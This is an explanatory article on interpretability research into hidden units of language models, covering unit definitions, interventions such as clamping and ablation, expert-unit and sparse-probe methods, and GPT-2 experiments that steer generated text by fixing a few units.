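# Concepts in the hidden units of language models, and how few units can steer what a model writes

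## What a unit is, and how one intervenes on it

A hidden unit is one of the individual numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have long asked whether a concept such as gender sits in a handful of units or spreads over thousands. They can test this in language models, the programs that continue a piece of text, by overwriting a few chosen units while the model runs and reading what it writes. This is called steering, and it leaves the model's weights (the values it learned in training) unchanged. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, reported that changing as few as three units could steer a model with 345 million parameters.

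How surprising it is that a few units can steer what a model writes depends on which numbers the researchers counted as units and what they did to them. Papers differ on both, but often use the same word, "neuron".

### From a text to its next token

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. In GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, each vector is a list of 1,280 numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the model turns the last token's final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model then either samples the next token from these probabilities or picks the most probable one, as *Failure by Interference*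 (2025) describes. It appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has two blocks. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so one running vector per token travels from the bottom of the model to the top. That running vector is the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write $x^l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$:

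$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attn}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Unrolled over all $L$ layers, as in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers added:

$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{\text{start}} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Delta x^l$$

A layer's output is a sum of its units' separate contributions, so an experimenter can change one unit's contribution and leave the rest of that layer's output as it was. But later layers take the altered stream as input, so the final effect can be larger than the original change, smaller, or even opposite to it.

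The equations also leave out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block uses it. Zhang and colleagues omit it for simplicity, as is common, but it matters for steering. After rescaling, a push of fixed length has less effect on a long stream vector than on a short one. The length of a push therefore means little on its own, and a more useful measure is the dose, which is that length relative to the typical length of the stream vector.

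### What one neuron does

The MLP block of a layer is a collection of neurons, 5,120 of them per layer in GPT-2 Large. Each neuron has an input vector $w_{\text{in}}$, a constant $b$ and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, its write vector. In GPT-2 the neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds that multiple of the write vector to the stream:

$$a = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{contribution} = a \, w_{\text{out}}$$

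The dot product is large when the stream points in the direction of $w_{\text{in}}$, so the neuron works as a crude pattern detector. GELU is the function $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It returns roughly $z$ when $z$ is large and roughly zero when $z$ is very negative, and it never falls below about −0.17. A GPT-2 neuron therefore either pushes the stream along its write vector or barely changes it.

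Many newer models use a gated version. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, give the contribution of one neuron under SwiGLU, the variant in Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo:

$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish has much the same shape as GELU, but it is multiplied by the second factor, which can take either sign, so the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The write vector is the same for every input, and the activation determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts.

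This makes a single neuron harder to interpret. Gerstner and Schütze studied one in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose write vector points towards the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the other factor negative, so the neuron pushed away from "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb like "meanwhile" or "instead". In 17.34% of cases both factors were negative, so their product was positive, and in the strongest of these "again" was the right next word or a plausible one. A search for only the largest positive activations would have found cases where both factors were positive, which showed no obvious pattern. The two signs of a neuron, called its poles, can have different effects, so Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a plus or minus after each neuron's number in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

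### Which numbers count as units

Suau and colleagues counted 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large. According to their appendix, they took the outputs of four linear layers in each of the model's 36 blocks. These outputs total nine times the model's width of 1,280, and 36 × 9 × 1,280 is 414,720. In GPT-2's design, three of the nine widths are the queries, keys and values, which determine what attention fetches and from where. One is the output of attention, four are the MLP's hidden layer, and the last is the MLP's output. Only the 184,320 hidden-layer units, or 44% of the total, correspond to MLP neurons. Even those are not quite activations in the sense above, because their values are taken before GELU is applied.

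Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, use "neurons" in yet another sense. Their units are the coordinates of each attention head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream. (An attention head is one of several parallel parts of an attention block.) This gives 147,456 units in Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, 86,016 in Llama 3.2 3B and 69,632 in Google's Gemma 3 4B, with no MLP neurons included. They report that intervening on fewer than 0.1% of neurons is enough to make a model perform a task, but that is a percentage of these coordinates only.

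The narrow sense of "neuron" is more common in 2026. Gerstner and Schütze, Zhang and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues all use the word only for units in the MLP's hidden layer. But Arora and colleagues, who look for the components that carry out a particular task, count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, so a circuit of 200 nodes may contain fewer than 200 different neurons.

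Percentages from different papers are therefore not comparable. Suau and colleagues needed a median of 15 units to balance "she" and "he" in GPT-2 Medium, which is 0.0067% of the units they counted but 0.015% of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons. The absolute number is easier to compare across papers, provided the reader knows what kind of unit was counted.

The kind of unit also affects the result. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, once using MLP activations as the units and once using the coordinates of the MLP's output. The circuits made of activations were about a hundred times smaller. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which gives those axes a meaning in the architecture (a "privileged basis"). The output coordinates have no such meaning, since one could rotate the axes of the residual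 stream, adjust the weights to match, and get much the same model with different numbers in every coordinate. If they are right, a count that includes both hidden neurons and output coordinates combines two rather different kinds of unit.

### Clamping, adding, scaling, ablating

Write $a$ for a unit's activation. The common interventions each replace it by something else:

- Clamping: $a \leftarrow c$. The unit takes a chosen value whatever the input. Suau and colleagues set $c$ to the unit's average over sentences that contain the concept.
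- Adding: $a \leftarrow a + \delta$. Ernst and colleagues do this, with a separate $\delta$ for every unit.
- Scaling: $a \leftarrow \alpha a$. Arora and colleagues use values of $\alpha$ between −4 and 4.
- Zero-ablation: $a \leftarrow 0$.
- Mean-ablation: $a \leftarrow \bar{a}$, the unit's average over a reference set of texts.

Adding $\delta$ to an MLP neuron is the same operation as adding $\delta\, w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. That makes it a special case of the steering vector, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$, in which $v$ can be any direction and usually has something in every coordinate. (Zhang and colleagues list one more operation, patching, where the new value of $a$ comes from a run on a different text.)

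A toy model shows how the interventions differ. Its stream has two coordinates, which are the final scores for "she" and "he". The starting vector and attention contribute (1, 1). Neuron 1 has activation 2 and write vector (1, 0), neuron 2 has activation 1 and write vector (0, 1), and neuron 3 has activation 0 and write vector (−1, 1). The scores come to (3, 2), and softmax over the two words gives "she" 73%. Over a large body of text, the three neurons' activations average 0.5, 1 and 0.4, and neuron 3's activation averages 1.5 on sentences about men.

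| Intervention | Neuron | Activation | Scores (she, he) | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | (3, 2) | 73% |
| Clamp to 1.5 | 3 | 0 → 1.5 | (1.5, 3.5) | 12% |
| Add 1 | 3 | 0 → 1 | (2, 3) | 27% |
| Scale by 4 | 3 | 0 → 0 | (3, 2) | 73% |
| Scale by 0.5 | 1 | 2 → 1 | (2, 2) | 50% |
| Zero-ablate | 1 | 2 → 0 | (1, 2) | 27% |
| Mean-ablate | 1 | 2 → 0.5 | (1.5, 2) | 38% |
| Zero-ablate | 3 | 0 → 0 | (3, 2) | 73% |
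| Mean-ablate | 3 | 0 → 0.4 | (2.6, 2.4) | 55% |

Scaling cannot activate a silent neuron, but clamping and adding can. Halving neuron 1 brings the toy model to its parity point, where "she" and "he" are equally likely. Zero-ablation and mean-ablation give different results in both cases. Mean-ablation switches the silent neuron 3 on by setting it to its average. Arora and colleagues use mean-ablation for their main results, although zero-ablation seems closer to actual removal. They warn that zeros can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case the damage may reveal little about what the unit was doing.

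Nothing comes after the toy's neurons, so it doesn't show how interventions interact in a real model. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ onto two branches and multiplies them, so that the output is $x^2$. Adding $\delta_1$ to the shared input changes the output by $2x\delta_1 + \delta_1^2$. Adding $\delta_2$ to one branch changes it by $x\delta_2$. Doing both adds another term, $\delta_1\delta_2$, which could not be predicted from either change alone. They saw similar behavior in Llama 3.2 3B when it translated English words into French. Some of the 16 units with the best predicted effect lowered the score of the right answer, and the effect of a push did not grow in proportion to its strength.

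### Local, distributed and superposed

A representation is local if one unit, or a very small set of units, represents a concept and does little else. If gender were represented this way, finding its unit would show where the model represents gender, and changing that unit would change gender without affecting other concepts.

In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three neurons that are each either on or off can form eight patterns. Arora and colleagues trace the idea that a network's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons to Paul Smolensky in 1986. It is then natural to describe a concept as a direction and to intervene on it with a steering vector. There are many possibilities between a single neuron and a pattern over many. Gerstner and Schütze cite 2023 work by Gurnee and colleagues, who argue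 that interpretable features are combinations of a few neurons, with the single neuron as the limiting case.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Suppose a model stores one concept along the direction (1, 1) in two neurons and another along (1, −1). The first neuron is active for both concepts, so nobody could tell from its activation alone which one is present. Zhang and colleagues point out that scaling or ablating such a neuron can have side effects on whatever else it takes part in.

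The two neurons just described hold only two concepts. Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the idea to Elhage and colleagues (2022). For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes this error. When two features are present at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works as long as features rarely occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that barely overlap. Researchers dispute whether language models store concepts this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons as coordinates of the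 architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

### Detecting, producing, depending

"The model has a gender neuron" can mean three things, and each calls for a different experiment.

A researcher can test whether a unit detects a concept without changing anything in the model. Suau and colleagues define a concept by two sets of sentences, one that contains it and one that does not, and measure how well the unit's activation ranks the first set above the second. A unit that ranks them well is an expert unit for the concept. Detection is only a correlation. Zhang and colleagues note that a strongly active component may have no influence on the output, for instance because a later layer cancels its effect.

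To test whether changing a unit is enough to produce a concept, one clamps the unit's value or adds to it on text where the concept is absent. In the toy model, neuron 3 passes this test, because clamping it makes "he" the likely word.

Testing whether a concept depends on a unit requires ablating the unit on text where the concept is present. A unit can fail this test and still pass the other two, for example because other units carry the same information. Suau and colleagues found that setting expert units to zero was not an effective way to remove a concept, although clamping the same kind of unit induced it.

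Researchers who study circuits ask related questions about whole sets of units. Arora and colleagues choose a measure $m$, such as the score of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. Let $m(M)$ be its value in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ its value with every unit mean-ablated. For a circuit $C$, with $\bar{C}$ standing for all the other units:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

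Here $m(C)$ comes from a run that keeps the circuit and ablates everything else, and $m(\bar{C})$ from a run that ablates only the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness. Faithfulness and steering test different kinds of sufficiency. Faithfulness measures whether the units can carry out a behaviour that the prompt already calls for, while steering tests whether they can bring about a behaviour that the prompt does not call for.

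In the toy, $m$ is the score of "she" minus the score of "he". Neuron 1 alone has a faithfulness of 0.65 and a completeness of 0.35. Neurons 1 and 3 together have the ideal values, a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Neuron 3 is inactive on this text and adds nothing to the stream, but it belongs in the circuit because mean-ablation would set it to its average activation, which would lower $m$. With zero-ablation, neuron 2 would replace neuron 3 in the circuit.

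## Finding units that respond to a concept

The simplest way to look for a unit that detects a concept is to run a model on text labelled for that concept, record the activations, and check which units' activations vary with the labels. This takes little enough computation to do for every unit.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known discovery of this kind comes from an older type of network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews. An LSTM reads text step by step and carries information forward in a state vector. This one read one byte at a time, and its state vector had 4,096 units. It was trained only to predict the next byte, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

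Radford and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicted from those units whether a review was positive. They added an L1 penalty, so the fit minimised

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on unit $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a weight shrinks, so a unit that improves the predictions only slightly ends up with a weight of exactly zero. When they looked at which units contributed most, one stood out. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of film reviews from IMDB correctly, while all 4,096 units together reached 92.88%. Fixing the unit at 1 or −1 also made the network write mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews.

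The two accuracies differ little, so the other 4,095 units add almost nothing to the first. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the network holds almost all its information about sentiment in one unit. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the other units would also add nothing if they held copies of the same information.

The paper suggests two ways the setting may also have helped. Sentiment probably predicts much of what comes next in a product review, and an LSTM's gates act on each unit separately, which may encourage single units to represent concepts. The paper also warns that what the network represents depends heavily on its training text. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, increasing the number of labelled examples ten-thousandfold raised accuracy by little more than 1%.

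### Scoring every unit on 1,641 concepts

Two years before their paper on steering with a few units, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, treated each unit of a transformer as a classifier instead of training a separate one. They assembled 1,641 concepts, each with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and as many as 1,000, but at least 100, that do not. The sentences came from OneSec, which labels one word per sentence with its meaning in the dictionary WordNet. For 1,344 "sense" concepts, the positive sentences use a keyword in one meaning and the negative sentences lack the keyword. For the other 297, called "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences use the same word in a different meaning, for example "chair" as a piece of furniture rather than a professorship.

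A unit takes a value at every token, and sentences differ in length. Suau and colleagues kept only the unit's largest value in each sentence (max-pooling), ranked the sentences by it and computed the average precision. Precision at rank $k$ is the share of positives among the top $k$ sentences. Average precision is the mean of this number over the ranks where the $P$ positive sentences stand:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{k\,:\,\text{sentence } k \text{ is positive}} \frac{\text{positives among the top } k}{k}$$

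Suppose a unit ranks six sentences as positive, positive, negative, positive, negative, negative. The positives are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, where the precision is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.92. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of a long list scores about the share of positives in the list.

The score depends only on how the sentences rank by activation, so a unit that rises from 0.01 to 0.02 when the concept appears can score as well as one that rises from 0 to 5. A unit whose activations are lowest on the three positive sentences separates the two sets perfectly but scores only (1/4 + 2/5 + 3/6)/3 = 0.38, so the search overlooks units that signal a concept by a low activation.

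RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model that reads whole sentences instead of continuing them, had 221,184 units to score. Nearly every sense concept had at least one unit with an average precision above 0.90, and the median concept had seven units at 0.95 or more. These scores are too high to be due to luck. If activations were independent noise and a concept had 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, the best of the 221,184 units would rank a positive sentence above a negative one in only about 69% of pairs.

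The sense concepts are an easy test, however. Their negative sentences never contain the keyword, so a unit that detects the word "chair" would score perfectly whatever the word meant. The homograph concepts remove this shortcut, and the scores drop sharply. GPT-2 Large had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.997 for 202 of the 1,344 sense concepts, but it had one that reached even 0.985 for only 10 of the 297 homograph concepts. RoBERTa-Large's best unit for telling "market" as commercial activity from "market" as a body of customers scored 0.523. Many units that seem to respond to a concept may therefore be responding to a word. The locations of the experts are consistent with this. Experts for sense concepts were most common in the early layers, while few homograph experts appeared in the first blocks, where attention has not yet added much context.

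The number of concepts with experts also depended on the type of layer. In GPT-2 Large, the MLP's hidden layers are only a third wider than the layers that compute queries, keys and values, but they had experts for about 3.5 times as many concepts. They had experts for more than ten times as many as the output layers of either the attention or the MLP block. This fits Arora and colleagues' suspicion that individual hidden units are more meaningful than output coordinates.

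Suau and colleagues also asked whether better models have more experts. They calculated the percentage of concepts for which each model has a good enough unit, and compared it with the model's published scores on GLUE and SQuAD, two sets of language-understanding tests. The squared correlation with the scores averaged 0.833, compared with 0.408 for the number of parameters. But the comparison covered at most five models, none of them a GPT-2, and the thresholds for a good enough unit, 0.997 and 0.985, were chosen to maximise the correlation. It is some reassurance that the thresholds hardly changed when the researchers chose them on one part of the tests and then on the rest, but they used the same few models for both parts.

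Their last measure is the overlap between concepts. For each concept they took the top 1% of units and divided the number of units that two concepts share by the number that belong to either. In RoBERTa-Large, "chair" the seat overlapped most with "table" (0.458) and "bed" (0.361), while "chair" the professorship overlapped with "fellow" (0.371) and "director" (0.297). Two random selections would overlap by about 0.005. The pattern shows that the units respond to more than spelling. It is awkward for the idea of a dedicated chair unit, though, because an overlap of 0.458 means that 63% of the top units for "chair" are also top units for "table". (The top 1% comes to some 2,200 units, so the handful of very best ones could still be more specific.)

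### How many neurons a classifier needs

Scoring units one at a time misses a concept that several units represent together. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) addressed this with sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations, and a sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons. They studied seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features, such as the language of a speech, the part of speech of a word or the gender of a named person. They used only MLP neurons and took the activations after GELU.

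They scored the probes by F1, which is $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, where recall is the share of true cases that the probe finds. The averages over models and features, using the best layer for each, were as follows.

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in mean activation | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
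| Search for the optimal subset | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

The first neuron accounts for most of the probe's score, and seven more add about 0.06 or 0.07. Eight random neurons also score fairly well, which suggests that traces of a feature are widespread. That row may overstate how well random neurons do, since Gurnee and colleagues report that they first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest difference in means. Some features were not sparse at all. On a dataset of true and false factual statements, the probe kept improving until it had about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy.

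In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Many single neurons separated a compound almost perfectly from phrases that shared one of its words, but on a wider corpus the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons still picked out "social security" nearly perfectly, because their other triggers differed. They took this as evidence of superposition. A neuron's strongest activations can also reveal little about what else it responds to. For one neuron that fires on "prime factors" and many other phrases, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

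Middle layers looked more orderly, with neurons that were active almost only in French text, Go code, or US patent documents. In the smallest model, setting the French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it for other languages. In the largest model, zeroing a single such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

On average, larger models used fewer neurons to represent a feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some features may instead split into more specific ones. For example, a small model could have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model.

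This makes the curve of F1 against $k$ hard to interpret. If one neuron does poorly but three together do well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a compound such as "living female footballer", with a dedicated neuron for each part. The choice of negative examples matters just as much. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, yet titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which are so rare in random text that they hardly affected the score.

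### Why rankings disagree

Sparse probing and average precision both rank units by how well they predict the label. The obvious alternative is the difference between a unit's mean activation with and without the concept. Gradient attribution uses the model's output instead. For an output score $m$ and an activation $a$, it computes

$$a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

which estimates how much $m$ would fall if the unit went to zero. It is a straight-line estimate, so it can fail when a change is large or several units change at once, as Ernst and colleagues found.

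Three invented units show how much the rankings can differ. Half of the sentences contain the concept, and the attribution is the average over those sentences.

| Unit | Activation without / with the concept | Average precision | Difference in means | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 / 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0 / 10 in one sentence of five, otherwise 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
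| C | 1 / 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each method ranks a different unit first. Unit A responds to the concept reliably but weakly. Unit B has a strong but unreliable response, which doesn't affect later layers. Unit C doesn't respond to the concept, but the output depends on it. For example, it might raise the score of every pronoun, including "she".

Real models show similar disagreements. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) compared three rankings of units, two from probes and one from the difference in means, for grammatical properties such as number and tense in nine languages. The units were the 768 coordinates of a layer's output in a multilingual version of BERT, another model that reads whole sentences. The top 100 units in the three rankings overlapped more than chance would predict but were far from identical.

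A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its ranking of units. In about half of the 156 cases, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another type did with its own best ranking. When Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked units and looked at the model's predictions, they found that ranking by difference in means best identified the units the model used, although it was not the best ranking for probing.

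Attribution methods differ even more from scores that ignore the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports correlations of −0.43 and −0.58 between two attribution methods and a score that combines weight size with activation, so neurons ranked high by attribution tend to rank low on the combined score. The attribution methods favoured early and middle layers, while scores based on magnitude favoured late ones. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched for groups of neurons over a million prompts and found that activation times gradient gave the best coverage, 9.94%, compared with 2.5% to 2.7% for scores based on activation alone.

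The penalty used to train a probe also affects which neurons it selects. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) describes how a stronger L1 penalty leaves fewer neurons, whereas an L2 penalty, on squared weights, favours groups of correlated neurons. A short list of neurons from an L1 probe may therefore reflect the penalty more than the model.

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used an L1 probe to find 45 to 62 of BERT's 9,216 layer-output coordinates that were enough to tell AI-written from human text with 86.5% to 97.2% accuracy, depending on which model had written the AI text. But when they set the selected coordinates to their averages, a second probe using all 9,216 lost little accuracy, because other coordinates carried the same signal. Likewise, the accuracies for the sentiment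 neuron don't rule out that other units carry sentiment too.

### Recognising Melville and writing like him

Literary style can be used to test whether units that separate two kinds of text also help to produce them. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) ran GPT-2 Medium on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and on an imitation by GPT-4, and compared the mean activations of the 32,768 MLP neurons in the last eight layers. Of these, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly between the two texts. This high share reflects the choice of texts more than literary style, because an 1853 story and a modern imitation differ in vocabulary, punctuation and much else, and almost any neuron will respond to some of those differences.

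Enkhbayar then set the most discriminating neurons of one layer to zero while the model continued three passages from the story. Removing one neuron lowered a score for literary style by 13.4%, and removing five lowered it by 8%. But removing ten raised it by 10.8%, and removing fifty raised it by 25.7%, from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with writing it.

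The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The score combines only short words, sentence length and commas, and there was no control that removed fifty random neurons. Amplifying the neurons that prefer Melville also produced shorter words, longer sentences and more commas, so amplifying and removing largely similar sets of neurons both counted as improvements. The unmodified model's sample continuation repeats Melville's own opening almost word for word, which leaves little style to improve. The paper also inconsistently reports the largest difference between the texts, as 1.4 standard deviations in the prose and 3.12 in the tables.

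Blicharz and Grunwald cite the paper as an example of the false positives that arise when researchers pick neurons by correlation alone. Gurnee and colleagues provide better evidence for that more modest point. They found individual neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, but removing these neurons had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts. Either the model had computed the fact earlier and these neurons merely reacted to it, or other neurons held the same information.

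## Fixing expert units to induce a concept: the GPT-2 experiments

A unit that detects a concept may contribute little to producing it, as Gurnee and colleagues found when they removed such neurons. The claim that three units can steer a model requires that some units that detect a concept also help produce it. In their 2022 paper, Suau and colleagues at Apple took the units with the highest average precision for a concept, fixed them at the values they have when the concept is present, and let the model write. They used GPT-2 Large for sample texts and GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) for a large test on gender.

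### Why a detector might help a model write

A language model gives any text $x$ a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Someone who wants text about birds needs samples from $p(x \mid y=c)$ instead, where $y=c$ means that the text contains the concept $c$. Bayes's rule splits this into two factors:

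$$p(x \mid y=c) \propto p(y=c \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The first factor is the probability that a given text contains the concept, and the second is the probability of that text in general. Suau and colleagues follow Geoffrey Hinton (1999) in treating the two factors as a product of experts, where each factor is a separate model and a text needs a reasonable score from both.

Suppose a model can continue "Once upon a time" with "a bird sang", which has probability 0.02, or "a man slept", which has probability 0.08. Without intervention, it writes the second four times as often as the first. If the concept factor for "bird" is 0.9 for the first text and 0.01 for the second, multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.018 and 0.0008, so the first text becomes about 22 times as likely as the second. The string "bird bird bird" would have a concept factor close to 1, but it stays rare because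 its probability as a text is tiny.

Two earlier methods get the concept factor from outside the language model. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021) adjusts the language model's output probabilities using a separate LSTM trained to predict whether a topic will come up later in a text. PPLM (Dathathri et al., 2020) uses gradients from an external concept model to shift the language model's activations towards a higher concept score. In the bag-of-words version, PPLM-BoW, the concept model is a list of words and needs no training.

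Suau and colleagues hypothesize that the language model already contains the concept factor, in the form of its expert units. They reason that a model continues the text so far, so football words become more likely when that text is about football. If some units register that the text is about football, fixing those units should make the model continue as if football had already come up.

The formula does not establish this. Bayes's rule holds for every probability distribution, so it also holds for a language model without a separate concept detector. Fixing a unit also differs from using it as a factor in a product. FUDGE's LSTM is such a factor and scores some continuations higher than others, whereas a fixed unit has the same value for every text and so can no longer distinguish text with the concept from text without it. The formula is best read as motivation for the experiments, which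 have to show whether later layers respond to the fixed value as they would if the concept were present.

### Fixing the top k units

The operation is called $do(c,k)$, after Judea Pearl's notation for interventions in the study of causes. It clamps each of the $k$ best expert units for the concept $c$ at a constant. For unit $m$:

$$z_m \leftarrow \frac{1}{N_c^+} \sum_{i=1}^{N_c^+} z_{m,i}$$

Here $N_c^+$ is the number of sentences that contain the concept, and $z_{m,i}$ is the unit's value on sentence $i$. The sentences without the concept affect only the ranking.

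As in their 2020 paper, Suau and colleagues represent each sentence by the unit's largest value over all its tokens. The constant is the average of these peaks over sentences with the concept, so it is higher than suggested by their description of it as the unit's typical value when the concept is present. Their conference slides give the example of a neuron that reaches 0.83, 1.74 and 0.98 on three such sentences, which the operation would fix at 1.18. In ordinary text, a neuron might come near its peak at one or two tokens in a sentence, whereas the fixed neuron stays there at every token.

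The only setting is $k$, the number of units fixed, which Suau and colleagues treat as the amount of the concept. They expect that fixing more units should raise the concept factor, with little loss of general fluency as long as $k$ is a tiny share of all units. If $k$ gets too large, they expect the text to become incoherent. The method needs no training and little computation. Scoring every unit on 1,500 sentences took them about 37 seconds with a graphics processor, but the experts have to be found again for each model.

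### Birds, football and two kinds of lead

For the concept "bird", Suau and colleagues print one continuation of "Once upon a time" at each of five settings, all from GPT-2 Large:

| Units fixed | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | Treasures worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a horse |
| 60 | "An invasion of house sparrows", followed by broken grammar |
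| 80 | Ancestors who "rode about on chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | A few garbled words about birds, then "bird" again and again |

The concept is absent at 40 units, present at 60 and 80, and has destroyed the text at 200. In terms of the product of experts, the last sample scores very well on the concept factor and terribly as text. One sample per setting is too little to show where these changes happen. Still, the 200 units are only 0.048% of all the units that Suau and colleagues counted, or about one in 2,000, so keeping $k$ to a tiny share of the total does not guarantee fluent text. The effect depends on how much the chosen units add to the stream and what later layers do with it, and the percentage is a poor guide to either. For the same reason, it is less remarkable than it sounds that so small a share of units can bring birds into a story.

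Inducing other concepts took similar numbers of units. With 20 units fixed for "football", GPT-2 Large was given OpenAI's prompt about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and wrote a story in which the unicorns become expert footballers and get their own federation. FUDGE's continuation mentioned football only once, in saying that the herd was about a football field away from a village. PPLM-BoW's continuation ended up repeating the word "football" dozens of times. Suau and colleagues chose each text from among that method's best, so these examples don't show how often each method succeeds.

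The examples for two senses of "lead" are meant to show that the method works on meaning and does not need a keyword, since neither generated text contains the word. With 50 units fixed for the sense of being ahead in a race, the model wrote about a left-hander who always started at the front and a man who rose to the podium. With 100 units fixed for the metal, it wrote a barely grammatical sentence about a crust layer on a nickel base, with zinc, copper and chrome.

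These samples show that fixing the units does more than insert a word, but not that the units distinguish the two senses of "lead". According to the paper's appendix, the negative sentences for a concept come from sentences labelled for other keywords, so the search never compared sentences about one sense with sentences about the other. A unit that responds to any text about metals would rank high for "lead" the metal, and fixing such units would likely produce text about nickel and zinc. This also explains how the example could succeed in GPT-2 Large, even though the 2020 paper had found very good units there for only a few homograph concepts.

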